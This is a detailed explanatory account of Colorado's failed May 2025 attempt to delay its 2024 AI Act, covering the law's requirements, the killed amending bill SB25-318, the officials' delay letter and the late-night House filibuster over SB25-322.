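# Governor Polis's May 2025 attempt to delay the Colorado AI Act

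## The 2024 law, the promise to revise it, and the bill that failed

In May 2025 Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, tried to postpone a state law on artificial intelligence that he had signed a year earlier. Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad US state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or similar things. Companies were to comply from February 1, 2026. On May 5, 2025, hours after a Senate committee killed a bill to amend the act, Polis and five other Democratic officials asked lawmakers to delay it until January 2027. The legislature adjourned two days later without doing so. The act never took effect in its 2024 form. The state replaced it with a 2026 law, SB 26-189, with a start date of January 1, 2027, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox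 Schiff.

### What the Colorado AI Act required

Two definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set the act's reach. A *consequential decision* is one with a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on what terms. A *high-risk AI system* is one that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in it. "Substantial factor" covers any AI output that helps with the decision and could change the outcome, so having a person sign off on the decision does not exempt the system.

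Suppose a finance company with 120 employees buys a scoring model from a software firm and uses it to screen car-loan applications. The software firm is the *developer* and the finance company is the *deployer*. The law required both to use reasonable care to protect applicants from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of age, race, disability, limited English or another protected trait. The word "impact" mattered to business. The Colorado Sun (2024) explained when Polis signed the bill that the law applied regardless of intent, so neither firm could answer a complaint by showing that nobody had meant the model to discriminate.

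The software firm had to give the finance company a summary of the training data, describe the model's known limits and risks, explain how it had tested for discrimination, and provide anything else the company needed for its own review. It also had to publish a statement about the high-risk systems it offered. If it learned that the model had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

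The finance company had more duties, starting with a risk management program judged against a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It had to complete an *impact assessment*, a written review of the model's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Before each decision, it had to tell the applicant that an AI system was involved. If it turned the applicant down, it had to give the main reasons, including what data the model used and how much it contributed to the decision. It also had to let the applicant correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

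Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), classifies a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. A company that had met the listed requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Banks subject to equivalent guidance from their regulators counted as compliant, as did insurers subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk program, the impact assessments and the public statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

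### Signed with reservations

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, wrote the bill. According to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states might copy. Then Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto that state's version. Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he pressed on, and both chambers gave the bill final approval on May 8, 2024, the last day of the session. The attorney general's office had the opposite concern from the governor's and testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

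Polis signed the bill on May 17 and wrote to lawmakers that he did so "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" for companies working in Colorado and argued that a patchwork of state rules could dampen innovation and competition. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his call for industry and other parties to "fine tune the provisions" before the law's planned start in February 2026. He also told reporters that there was ample time to improve the law.

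Companies believed Polis, and within a month about 200 technology executives and investors had written to complain, including two men who had founded the start-up program Techstars with him. One signatory, the telecom founder Dan Caruso, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that a grocery store using AI at the checkout might face new reporting duties even if it had not helped make the software. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group of more than 300 companies, had already objected to the right to appeal, arguing that applicants could not know whether discrimination was behind a refusal and so could appeal any refusal they disliked.

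On June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's author, Rodriguez, committed in an open letter to revising the law before it took effect (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They would narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones, and aim the rules at developers rather than at smaller companies that only use AI inside someone else's software. They wanted to replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and to define the consumer's right of appeal as an appeal to the attorney general. They also promised to consider other measures to help early-stage companies. They wrote that they "remain open to delays" so that Colorado could stay in step with other states. This was eleven months before Polis asked for a delay.

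Consumer advocates saw this as a surrender. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the Sun that the changes "would completely neuter the law". He also objected to the timing, because a task force with labor and consumer members had not yet held its first meeting.

### What the task force settled, and what it did not

Lawmakers had set up that body in a separate 2024 act, House Bill 24-1468, which turned an older task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Rodriguez chaired it. Its 26 members included Scherer, several technology executives, a union lobbyist, academics and four legislators. The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

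The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, sorted the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement. They apparently agreed on "a handful of relatively minor" revisions, but the report gives no examples. On a second group, they accepted that a problem existed but had not settled on wording. These changes concerned which decisions count as consequential, which technologies to exempt, what developers must give deployers, and when an impact assessment is due. The changes in a third group were linked, and no member would concede one without seeing how the others would be settled. This group included the definition of algorithmic discrimination, because the definition's importance depended on what companies would have to do about such discrimination.

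The members disagreed outright on the remaining issues, and the task force made no substantive recommendation on them. These issues included most of the executives' complaints: the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care and whether to keep it, the 50-employee exemption, trade secrets, the appeal right, and a chance for companies to cure violations before the attorney general acted. The task force also listed the timing of the law's implementation, qualified with "potentially". It had met six times and settled little of the dispute. Rodriguez nonetheless assured members that the legislature would eventually amend the law, according to Byte Back, a newsletter that covered the last hearing.

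### What SB25-318 would have changed

Rodriguez introduced his amending bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session's end. In The Denver Gazette's *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* he described it as far from finished. It ran to 36 pages all the same, and on several points that the task force had left open it came down on one side. The main changes in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) were these:

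| | Colorado AI Act | SB25-318 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group | Use of an AI system that results in a violation of an existing anti-discrimination law |
| Duty of reasonable care | On developers and deployers | Repealed for both |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Repealed |
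| Exemption for small deployers | Fewer than 50 employees | Fewer than 500 from January 2027, 250 from April 2028, 100 from April 2029 |
| Notices and explanations to consumers | February 1, 2026 | May 1, 2026 |
| Developer documents, risk programs, impact assessments | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Start of enforcement | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The new definition referred to statutes that companies already knew, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It is hard to say how much this would have changed in court, since the 2024 definition also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Repealing the duty of care was the larger concession. It would have removed the general obligation to prevent foreseeable discrimination but kept the requirements for documents and notices.

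The bill would have let the finance company with 120 employees operate until the spring of 2029 without a risk program or impact assessments, and without offering applicants corrections or appeals under the act, as long as it met the exemption's other conditions. The company might have avoided those duties permanently, because the bill limited them to systems that decide "without meaningful human involvement". A loan officer who seriously weighed the score and had authority to overrule it would have been enough human involvement to avoid them.

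The bill would also have let start-up developers with little revenue and little outside investment put off several disclosures if customers used their systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year, a limit that would have fallen to 2,500 by 2029. Employers using AI only to recruit outside candidates would have had a separate exemption, at first for companies of any size.

Other clauses would have made the law stricter. A deployer would have had to name the product and its developer, describe which aspects of a person's finances, health or behavior the system evaluated and how, and give its main reasons for a refusal within 30 days. A deployer that could not make those disclosures accurately could not have used the system. Impact assessments would also have had to cover accessibility, labor law, privacy and unfair trade practices. A company that found and fixed its own violation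 could have used that as a defense only if it had acted within seven days, had not been negligent, and had affected fewer than 1,000 consumers.

The bill did about half of what the June 2024 letter had promised. It ended the reports to the attorney general and considerably eased the requirements on smaller companies. But it increased what companies had to tell consumers, and it kept the appeal to the deployer, for fewer kinds of decision, instead of creating the appeal to the attorney general that the letter had promised.

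According to Legislative Council Staff's nonpartisan *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025), the bill would have delayed most of the regulatory requirements by about a year. Consumer notices would have come due in May 2026, with no enforcement until January 2027. For the costliest duties, the bill already contained the date that Polis would request on the evening after it failed.

### The last three days

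The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) reported that Monday, May 5, was the last day to introduce a bill that could still pass. A bill introduced that late also needed special permission. The legislature had to adjourn by midnight on Wednesday, May 7, and Colorado's constitution requires each chamber to consider a bill on two separate days. At *second reading* the chamber, sitting as a committee of the whole, debates and amends the bill and gives it preliminary approval. It takes the final vote at third reading. A bill therefore needed second reading in its second chamber by Tuesday. The Colorado AI Act itself had passed on the same schedule in 2024, with House second reading on May 7 and the final votes on May 8.

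SB25-318 reached the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee that Monday at 11:23 a.m. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), Rodriguez opened by handing out amendment L.017, a "strike below", which replaces the body of a bill with new text. Reporters described it as a short delay of the Colorado AI Act but disagreed on the new date. The Gazette gave April 1, 2026. The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) gave April 14, but it also described a two-month delay, which fits April 1 slightly better. The committee's summary names no date. Either date would have given lawmakers returning on January 14, 2026 at least eleven weeks to amend the law before it took effect, compared with 18 days under the existing date.

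Nine witnesses testified, and none of them supported the bill. Four speakers for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Three more asked for amendments on behalf of the Colorado Bankers Association and two national technology groups, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, took a neutral position but said industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still would not accept it. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association argued that under the bill's new wording a bank would have to notify the customer each time it blocked a card payment as suspected fraud.

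Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, had served on the task force. She asked the committee to delay the law until the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked her whether his bill was at least an improvement. She answered that her board had considered that question, and that if it had thought so, the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill.

Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had also sat on the task force, then offered amendment L.014, which the Gazette said would have moved the date to January 2027. It failed 3–4. Baisley and his fellow Republicans Larry Liston and Rod Pelton voted for it, and Democrats Rodriguez, Jessie Danielson, Iman Jodeh and Katie Wallace voted against it. The Gazette's report that the committee considered neither amendment is correct only for L.017, on which the committee recorded no vote. The L.014 roll call appears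 in the committee's summary and in the Colorado General Assembly's *Votes SB25-318* (2025).

Less than a minute after the motion on L.014, Rodriguez moved to *postpone indefinitely*, the motion Colorado committees use to kill a bill. It passed 5–2, with Liston joining the four Democrats and Baisley and Pelton voting no. Rodriguez said afterwards that neither side had been happy with the bill. When the Sun asked Polis about it that afternoon, he had no update. Later that day, he and five other officials sent lawmakers the May 5 letter.

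## Who asked for a delay to January 2027, and why

Polis appears to have made no public call for a later start date between January and May 5, 2025. The June 2024 letter had left a delay open, but during the session he pressed for a different law. His press secretary, Shelby Wieman, said afterwards that he had been clear "throughout this session" that the act needed "key changes" (Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*).

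The Colorado Sun wrote that the death of SB25-318 appeared to catch Polis off guard, and The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) reported that few people seemed more surprised. There had been warnings, though. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025) reports that Rodriguez told the committee he had realized "a couple of weeks ago" that the bill was not reaching a consensus, and that industry was already calling for January 2027. The unexpected part was that Rodriguez also dropped the short delay he had brought to the hearing.

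The committee killed SB25-318 at 12:15 p.m. MLex's notice of the letter, *Colorado AG, governor, Denver mayor, federal lawmakers urge delaying AI Act* (2025), is timestamped 23:26 GMT, or 5:26 p.m. in Denver. A member might still have introduced a new bill in the House that day, but the House had finished its work by then. Wieman later said Polis had joined the appeal "before the bill died". That is wrong if "the bill" means SB25-318, but it would be right if it means the House bill to which members tried to attach a delay on Tuesday night.

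### The letter and its signatories

Six Democrats signed the May 5 letter: Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. None of them had a vote in the legislature. Rodriguez, who had signed the June 2024 letter with Polis and Weiser, did not sign this one.

Bennet and Weiser were rivals for the Democratic nomination to succeed Polis, who was term-limited. Both signed, so neither could use the delay against the other. Colorado's other US senator, John Hickenlooper, declined to sign. His office told KUNC (*As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*, 2025) that, as a former governor, he knew it could be unhelpful for federal officials to get involved in state matters.

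The letter's signatories wrote that months of discussion had brought "many ideas, concerns, and priorities to the table", but that with "just hours remaining" in the session, it was clear the work needed more time if the law was to be "effective and implementable". They argued that a pause until January 2027 would let consumer advocates, businesses and other states agree on a "balanced, future-ready framework" that protected privacy and fairness without driving companies out of Colorado.

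The six officials asked only for a later effective date, whereas the June 2024 letter had named specific revisions, such as a narrower definition of AI and an appeal to the attorney general. The new request was simple enough to act on in two days, but lawmakers could not tell from it what law the officials wanted Colorado to have in 2027.

### Weiser's written testimony

The attorney general made a much fuller case the same day in written testimony to the Senate committee, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025). He called the bill "inadequate" and recommended delaying the act by one year if lawmakers could not fix it before they adjourned, so that the state would not have to "implement a problematic law".

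Part of his complaint was that lawmakers had passed the act quickly, without the fuller deliberation that the Colorado Privacy Act had received. He would have preferred national leadership and called state action a "second best strategy" given Congress's failure to deal with data privacy, social media or AI. He worried that Colorado would impose duties on companies while other states were still working out what those duties should be.

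His main objection was to the burden on deployers. More and more ordinary software contains AI, so a law covering everyone who uses AI to make important decisions reaches many unprepared organizations. Weiser suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions. Developers would take over the impact assessments, because they design products for expected uses and can foresee which ones might lead to discrimination.

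Weiser wanted to exempt startups from the assessments, using the limits for a state tax credit as a guide: no more than $10 million in capital raised, $5 million in revenue and five years in existence. He also wanted an exemption for companies "under a certain size" but gave no number. SB25-318 already contained the same two dollar limits, according to Reason Foundation (2025), a libertarian think tank. But the bill used them mainly to postpone some of a startup's disclosures, which was less than Weiser wanted.

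Under his proposal, the finance company with 120 employees would have to tell car-loan applicants about its scoring model, and the software firm would have to assess the model. If the software firm were four years old and within the dollar limits, nobody would have to write an assessment. Even an established developer might not know how the finance company used the scores, such as where it set the cut-off for refusing a loan. Weiser conceded that the content of developers' assessments needed "further reflection".

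He ended by saying that the duties on deployers, even as SB25-318 would have amended them, would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when his office testified to lawmakers considering the act that the act had too few guardrails.

### What business groups wanted

Business had asked for a delay well before the governor did. In comments that appear to date from before the 2025 session, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, sought a recommendation for a later date "at a minimum", along with amendments to the act. It argued that companies already faced uncertainty and that, if the law were extended to more companies, those companies would have even less time to prepare.

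At the May 5 hearing, Saunders defended the Colorado Technology Association's request for a date at the end of 2026 by pointing out that Colorado was still "the only state in the country" with such a law. She said similar bills elsewhere had died or been vetoed. The governors of California and Virginia had each vetoed one. Her members worried that being the only state would hurt competitiveness, she said, but they worried even more about the technical work of implementing the law. Ruthie Barko of TechNet told the committee that similar bills had stalled in six other states since Polis signed Colorado's. Business leaders estimated that technology accounted for $106 billion of the state's output and 10% of its jobs, and warned that companies would leave.

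Gary Shapiro (2025), chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association, a separate national group, wrote to Polis on May 19. He thanked Polis for trying to delay the act and asked him to use a special session to seek a delay until 2027. If lawmakers waited until their next regular session, Shapiro wrote, companies would have to spend the rest of 2025 preparing to comply with a law that might then change. He argued that this would waste money that could have gone into new jobs and make companies from other states hesitate to invest in Colorado. He also reminded Polis that the association grades states on innovation, and that Colorado's approach to AI would probably affect its future grades.

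He did not estimate the waste. Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year under a comparable California law that applies to larger businesses, but the two laws differ, so the figure is a rough guide at best. A large company could easily absorb such a cost, but a small software firm might struggle, since the Colorado AI Act's small-company exemption covered only deployers.

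### Schools, universities and hospitals

Wieman said after the session that lawmakers had failed to delay the act "despite strong support from small businesses, school districts, institutions of higher education, hospitals" and others. Representative William Lindstedt, who led the House attempt, also said he had heard from school districts and higher education. These institutions had an interest in the matter because the act could apply to them too. A university that used AI to rank applicants, for example, could be a deployer with much the same duties as a lender.

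FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) lists the positions that lobbyists registered on SB25-318. The Colorado Association of School Executives, the University of Northern Colorado, Metropolitan State University of Denver, Denver Health, Children's Hospital Colorado, the Colorado Hospital Association, Amazon and Google all appear as "amending", meaning they wanted changes to the bill. A later date may have been one of those changes, but the register does not record which ones they sought, and the organizations' own public statements from May 2025 are scarce.

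The hospital association reviewed the session for its members on May 14. In the slides, *Health Care Under the Gold Dome*, Young and Frazier (2025) noted that SB25-318 would have delayed the act until January 1, 2027, but neither endorsed nor opposed the delay. They did complain about the cost of implementing 442 state laws affecting hospitals over six years, which suggests why hospitals might have welcomed more time.

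Schools showed clearer support for a delay in August 2025, when a special session considered one. Matt Cook of the Colorado Association of School Boards asked a committee to approve it so that districts could consult their communities, according to an apparently machine-written account on Citizen Portal. An opinion article in Sentinel Colorado later described concern among schools and hospitals that compliance would drain limited resources. This makes Wieman's claim plausible, but the direct evidence for it from May comes from politicians who wanted the delay themselves.

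### Reasons to change the date and reasons to change the law

Many of these complaints would have been just as valid in January 2027. If developers should write the impact assessments, giving deployers another eleven months does not shift that duty to developers. A delay would have postponed the burden on Weiser's office without reducing it. Barko's objections were also mostly about content. She wanted a clearer definition of "substantial factor", better protection for trade secrets, and more than the seven days that SB25-318 allowed for curing a violation. These arguments support a delay only if lawmakers would use the time to amend the act.

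The reaction to SB25-318 also suggests that the content of the rules mattered more to businesses than the start date. The bill would have moved enforcement and the costliest duties to January 2027, but the Colorado Technology Association still opposed it. Some of the hostility was about the short notice, because companies had only a week to study the text. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a member of the task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch". But a company that mainly wanted more time to comply would have had good reason to support it.

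Shapiro's argument about wasted preparation is the best one for a delay itself. It holds even if the 2024 act was a good law, as long as lawmakers were likely to change it, and Rodriguez himself expected more changes. The legislative calendar made the problem worse because lawmakers would return just 18 days before the act took effect. A January 2027 date would have given them the whole 2026 session to revise it, and companies more than seven months after that to prepare. It would also have helped Weiser's office, which faced writing detailed rules for a law whose text was still in dispute. But job and loan applicants would have waited eleven months longer for notices, explanations and appeals.

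The May 5 letter's main argument for a delay was that the talks were unfinished, which justifies a delay only if further talks were likely to succeed. Rodriguez expected them to succeed, and told reporters after the session that he would bring the parties together again within weeks and that lawmakers would have "more consensus" when they returned to the subject (The Colorado Sun, 2025). But he said the problem had been finding a balance between business and consumers, and added, "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that".

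Saunders and Weiser worried about Colorado's isolation, which was a reason to wait only if other states or Congress were going to act. The signatories disagreed about what Congress should do. On May 22, 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Polis's office told Reason Foundation that he supported overriding state laws "for several years" while Congress wrote national rules, and KUNC reported that he would ideally have wanted a shorter ban. Weiser joined 39 other state attorneys general in opposing the ban.

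Weiser accepted in a later letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, that strong federal rules could replace state ones in most areas if state attorneys general could enforce them. A long and broad moratorium without such rules, he wrote, "promises great mischief". Bennet took a similar view in December 2025, after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In his office's press release, *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025), he called the order "a dangerous overreach of power" and said that states must be free to write their own rules until Congress passed a law. Polis still favored a national framework that month, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025), though he was encouraged by the prospect of a new state bill in 2026. In May, Polis was willing to see Congress suspend state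 AI laws for several years, while Weiser wanted Colorado to stay free to regulate, but they could sign the same letter because it dealt only with the law's effective date.

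## Who resisted the delay, and how it died in the House

Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat from Arvada, led the resistance to the January 2027 date. She had sponsored the Colorado AI Act in the House and had been vice chair of the task force. She accepted that the law needed changes and had sponsored SB25-318 in the House, which would have made them, but she did not want to give companies most of another year before the law applied to them.

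### The case against waiting

Denver7's *In the final hours of the 2025 legislative session, state lawmakers push* (2025) quotes Titone as saying that companies "have had a lot of time already" to work out how to comply. Polis had signed the act almost a year earlier, and almost nine months remained before it took effect. For most of that year, though, the governor, the attorney general and the act's author had been promising to change it, and Titone's bill to change it was only eight days old, so a company that put off preparing had some excuse. Her argument is stronger for duties that appeared in both the 2024 act and SB25-318, such as notices to consumers. A bank could have started listing the systems it used in lending decisions without knowing which version would take effect.

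Titone also thought that keeping the February date would lead to a compromise. She said people would work harder between sessions and have a bill ready when lawmakers returned on January 14, and she suggested that the task force could start meeting again. The Sum & Substance reported that she was frustrated that AI industry leaders did not start calling legislators until after Rodriguez killed SB25-318, when they warned that companies might have to leave.

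Those calls are some evidence for her view. The Colorado Technology Association opposed SB25-318 while its members could still hope for something better, and the industry became alarmed once the 2024 text looked likely to take effect. But the industry then demanded a later date and showed no new interest in the bill it had just turned down. The two sides had also failed to agree during the 2025 session, even though the February deadline was already in place.

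Her third worry was repeal. She said that companies given more and more time were "going to try to repeal the law" because repeal would be so profitable. She also expected one delay to lead to others, leaving large technology companies without substantial oversight. Her warning about repeal was a claim about motives, and at the May 5 hearing the business groups had asked for amendments and more time, not repeal. Her forecast of further delay was more accurate, as lawmakers postponed the law that August over her objections, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

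During the floor debate, Titone offered an amendment to move the law's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). The Colorado Sun gave the same date for the short delay Rodriguez had brought to the Senate committee the day before. The 2026 session could run until May 13, so lawmakers would still have been at the Capitol when the law took effect.

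The choice of date therefore mattered more than the number of extra months suggests. Under Titone's amendment, a deadlock in the spring of 2026 would have left companies subject to the 2024 law. She feared that with a January 2027 date, lawmakers could end the 2026 session without an agreement and postpone the law again before anyone had to comply. But a January 2027 deadline would also have put some pressure on negotiators, because the 2026 session would have been the last regular one before either date.

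Representative Yara Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, was Titone's main ally on the floor. Her part in the dispute is clearer from her amendments than from any public statement of her reasons. Rodriguez had explained his reasons after withdrawing SB25-318, saying that people distrusted AI more every year, that the bill had been about trust and transparency, and that "an industry that's never been regulated has fought this".

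No labor or consumer group seems to have publicly opposed the January 2027 date in the roughly 30 hours between the May 5 letter and the House debate. The closest is Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, who testified on SB25-318 before the six officials sent their letter. She told the Senate committee that companies were already using AI in ways that affected workers and consumers but would not tell them when or how. She blamed the lack of a deal on disagreement within the technology industry. Her point about disclosure counts against any delay, since people would remain uninformed in the meantime. But Forseth was neutral on SB25-318, which would itself have delayed the notices by three months, and she did not say what she thought of an eleven-month delay.

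### Why SB25-322

By Tuesday, May 6, it was too late for a new bill, so supporters of a delay needed one that had already passed the Senate and was due for second reading in the House that day. SB25-322 met both conditions, and its subject was close enough to the AI law to make the attempt plausible.

SB25-322 concerned *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and other evidence from the other. It would have clarified the attorney general's responsibilities for discovery requests in cases the attorney general had brought. The Senate's business committee took it up less than a minute after Rodriguez moved to kill SB25-318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-322* (2025) shows that the committee spent about twelve minutes on the bill, approved it 7–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list for uncontroversial bills. Rodriguez voted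 for it. All 35 senators voted for it the next day, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* (2025).

SB25-322 appealed to supporters of the delay mainly because of its title. Colorado's constitution limits an ordinary bill to one subject, which the title must clearly express. As introduced, the bill concerned "the management of consumer protection claims by the attorney general". The Colorado AI Act is a consumer protection law that only the attorney general can enforce, so supporters could argue that changing its date fell within that subject. The bill's House sponsor, Representative Shannon Bird, a Democrat from Westminster, was willing to let them try to add the delay to it.

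However, the bill reached the House with a longer, narrower title that covered consumer protection claims only "in relation to discovery requests" during litigation by the attorney general. Colorado Politics attributed the change to the House Finance Committee, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) shows that the committee sent the bill on unamended, so the change must have come from the Senate.

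The narrower title most likely came from amendment L.004, which senators adopted 19–16 on Tuesday, just before they passed the bill with no votes against. An attempt to keep the AI delay out would explain the close vote, since the May 5 letter had gone out the previous afternoon. But L.002, the only other Senate amendment, could have narrowed the title instead. The committee had adopted it without objection.

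House Finance voted 11–2 at 4:28 p.m. on Tuesday to send the bill to the full House. Titone made the motion, and she, Zokaie and Lindstedt all voted for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). Six hours later, Titone was trying to stop the bill.

In the hours before the floor vote, IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in SB25-322, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a reprinted Denver Post report. The coalition was presumably concerned about the delay. IBM and Motorola may have had another reason, because an earlier version of the bill apparently exempted some information technology equipment from Colorado's right-to-repair law.

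### Lindstedt's amendment

At about 10:20 p.m., House Majority Leader Monica Duran, a Democrat from Wheat Ridge, asked for and got a one-hour limit on debate. House leaders usually reserved such limits for fiercely partisan bills that Republicans were likely to filibuster, but this time they expected a fellow Democrat to do so.

Representative William Lindstedt then offered amendment L.005. The official text has Lindstedt's name on it, and Government Technology reported that Bird only spoke in support, although Colorado Politics named Bird as the author. Lindstedt told the House that "cooler heads must prevail". He said that lawmakers had failed to get the rules right that year, that people could lose their jobs as a result, and that he did not want to return for the same discussion later in the year. He was referring to a special session, which the governor could call if the legislature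 did nothing.

Lindstedt's four-page *House Floor Amendment* (2025) mostly replaced one date with another. It delayed the duties of developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including reasonable care and consumer notices, from February 1, 2026 to January 1, 2027. It moved the attorney general's power to demand a company's documents to the same date. The closing lines also restored the bill's original, broader title, which the Senate had narrowed. The narrower title had not prevented the attempt, but it meant that the House was openly widening the bill's subject to fit the amendment.

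The amendment would have given companies a longer delay than SB25-318 but no lasting relief. The finance company with 120 employees would have had eight more months before it had to notify loan applicants. But from January 2027 it would have had to meet every requirement of the 2024 law for a business of its size, without any of the exemptions or repeals in SB25-318.

L.005 kept the February 1, 2026 date for the Colorado AI Act's requirement that companies tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, whether or not the system was high-risk. But the amendment also required companies to disclose that the system "is used and is the principal basis for a consequential decision". Read literally, this would have required a shop whose chatbot only answered questions about deliveries to tell its customers something false. Lindstedt may have wanted the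 extra statement only from companies whose systems did make such decisions, but the amendment did not say so.

Titone spoke for most of the hour. The House rejected her April 14 date, which was probably amendment L.007, the only one recorded as lost at second reading. It adopted L.005 and L.011. Colorado Politics reported that Zokaie won a vote to replace the bill's *safety clause* with a *petition clause*, which was probably L.011.

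Zokaie's change could have undone the delay even if the bill had passed. A safety clause declares a bill necessary for the public peace, health or safety, which lets it take effect as soon as the governor signs it and protects it from a referendum. A bill with a petition clause normally takes effect 90 days after the session ends, and during that time opponents can collect signatures to force a statewide vote. Without a petition, the delay would have taken effect in August 2025, well before the Colorado AI Act's start date in February 2026. A successful petition would have put the delay on hold until a vote in November 2026, and the Act would have taken effect as planned. Collecting enough signatures would have been expensive, and there is no sign that anyone had a campaign ready.

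### Three recorded votes

Debate closed after 11:30 p.m., and the committee of the whole approved the amended bill by voice vote. Because the committee of the whole is formally a committee, the House still had to adopt its report to finish second reading. Members could try to reverse what they had just decided by offering amendments to the report, which went to recorded votes.

Duran tried to prevent this by moving the *previous question*, a motion to end debate and vote at once. It failed 30–34. If three members who voted no had voted yes, the motion would have passed and the House would have voted on the report with time to spare.

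The legislature's summary of the vote gives only the totals, so it does not show who joined Titone. But Democrats held 43 of the 65 seats and Republicans 22, so even if every Republican had voted no, at least a dozen Democrats must have refused to support their majority leader.

The next vote suggests that many of those who refused to end debate were not against the delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025) sets out Zokaie's motion, H.001, to change the report to show that SB25-322, as amended, had lost. The motion was the night's most direct vote on whether to kill the bill. It failed 18–46, so at least 15 of the members who had kept debate open voted minutes later to keep the bill alive. Minority parties seldom like motions that cut off debate, and some Democrats may have been reluctant to silence a colleague.

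FastDemocracy's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists the members on each side of H.001. Seventeen Democrats and one Republican, Stephanie Luck, voted to kill the bill, while 26 Democrats and 20 Republicans voted against killing it. The delay thus had a large majority in the House that night, but it depended on Republican votes, and two-fifths of the House Democrats, the governor's own party, voted to kill the bill. Some of those 17 may have objected mainly to using an unrelated bill for the delay.

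Duran was one of the 17. Her vote is hard to explain because she had arranged the time limit and tried to end debate. She seems to have given no public reason for it. She may have wanted to end the standoff before midnight, which killing the bill would have done.

A second amendment to the report, H.002, failed 12–52. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) records the roll call at 11:52:08 p.m. Ten Democrats voted with Titone and Zokaie: Bacon, Carter, Hamrick, Jackson, Lieder, Lindsay, Rebekah Stewart, Story, Valdez and Woodrow. Duran voted no this time. The opponents lost heavily again, but the two votes used up most of the remaining half hour.

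### Midnight

Titone then began to slowly discuss a third amendment to the report. Colorado Politics reported that Zokaie had at least four amendments for her to offer. Newspapers called the speech a filibuster, and Titone had talked for much of the evening, but this last part took less than eight minutes. At 11:59 p.m., Duran interrupted her and asked the House to carry the rest of its calendar over to Wednesday.

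That ended the attempt to delay the act. Because the House had not adopted the report, SB25-322 had not completed second reading, and the constitution's two-day rule barred it from having both second and third readings on Wednesday. The attorney general's discovery provisions, which no senator had opposed, failed with the bill. Weiser's office lost them because of the attempt to pass the delay he had requested.

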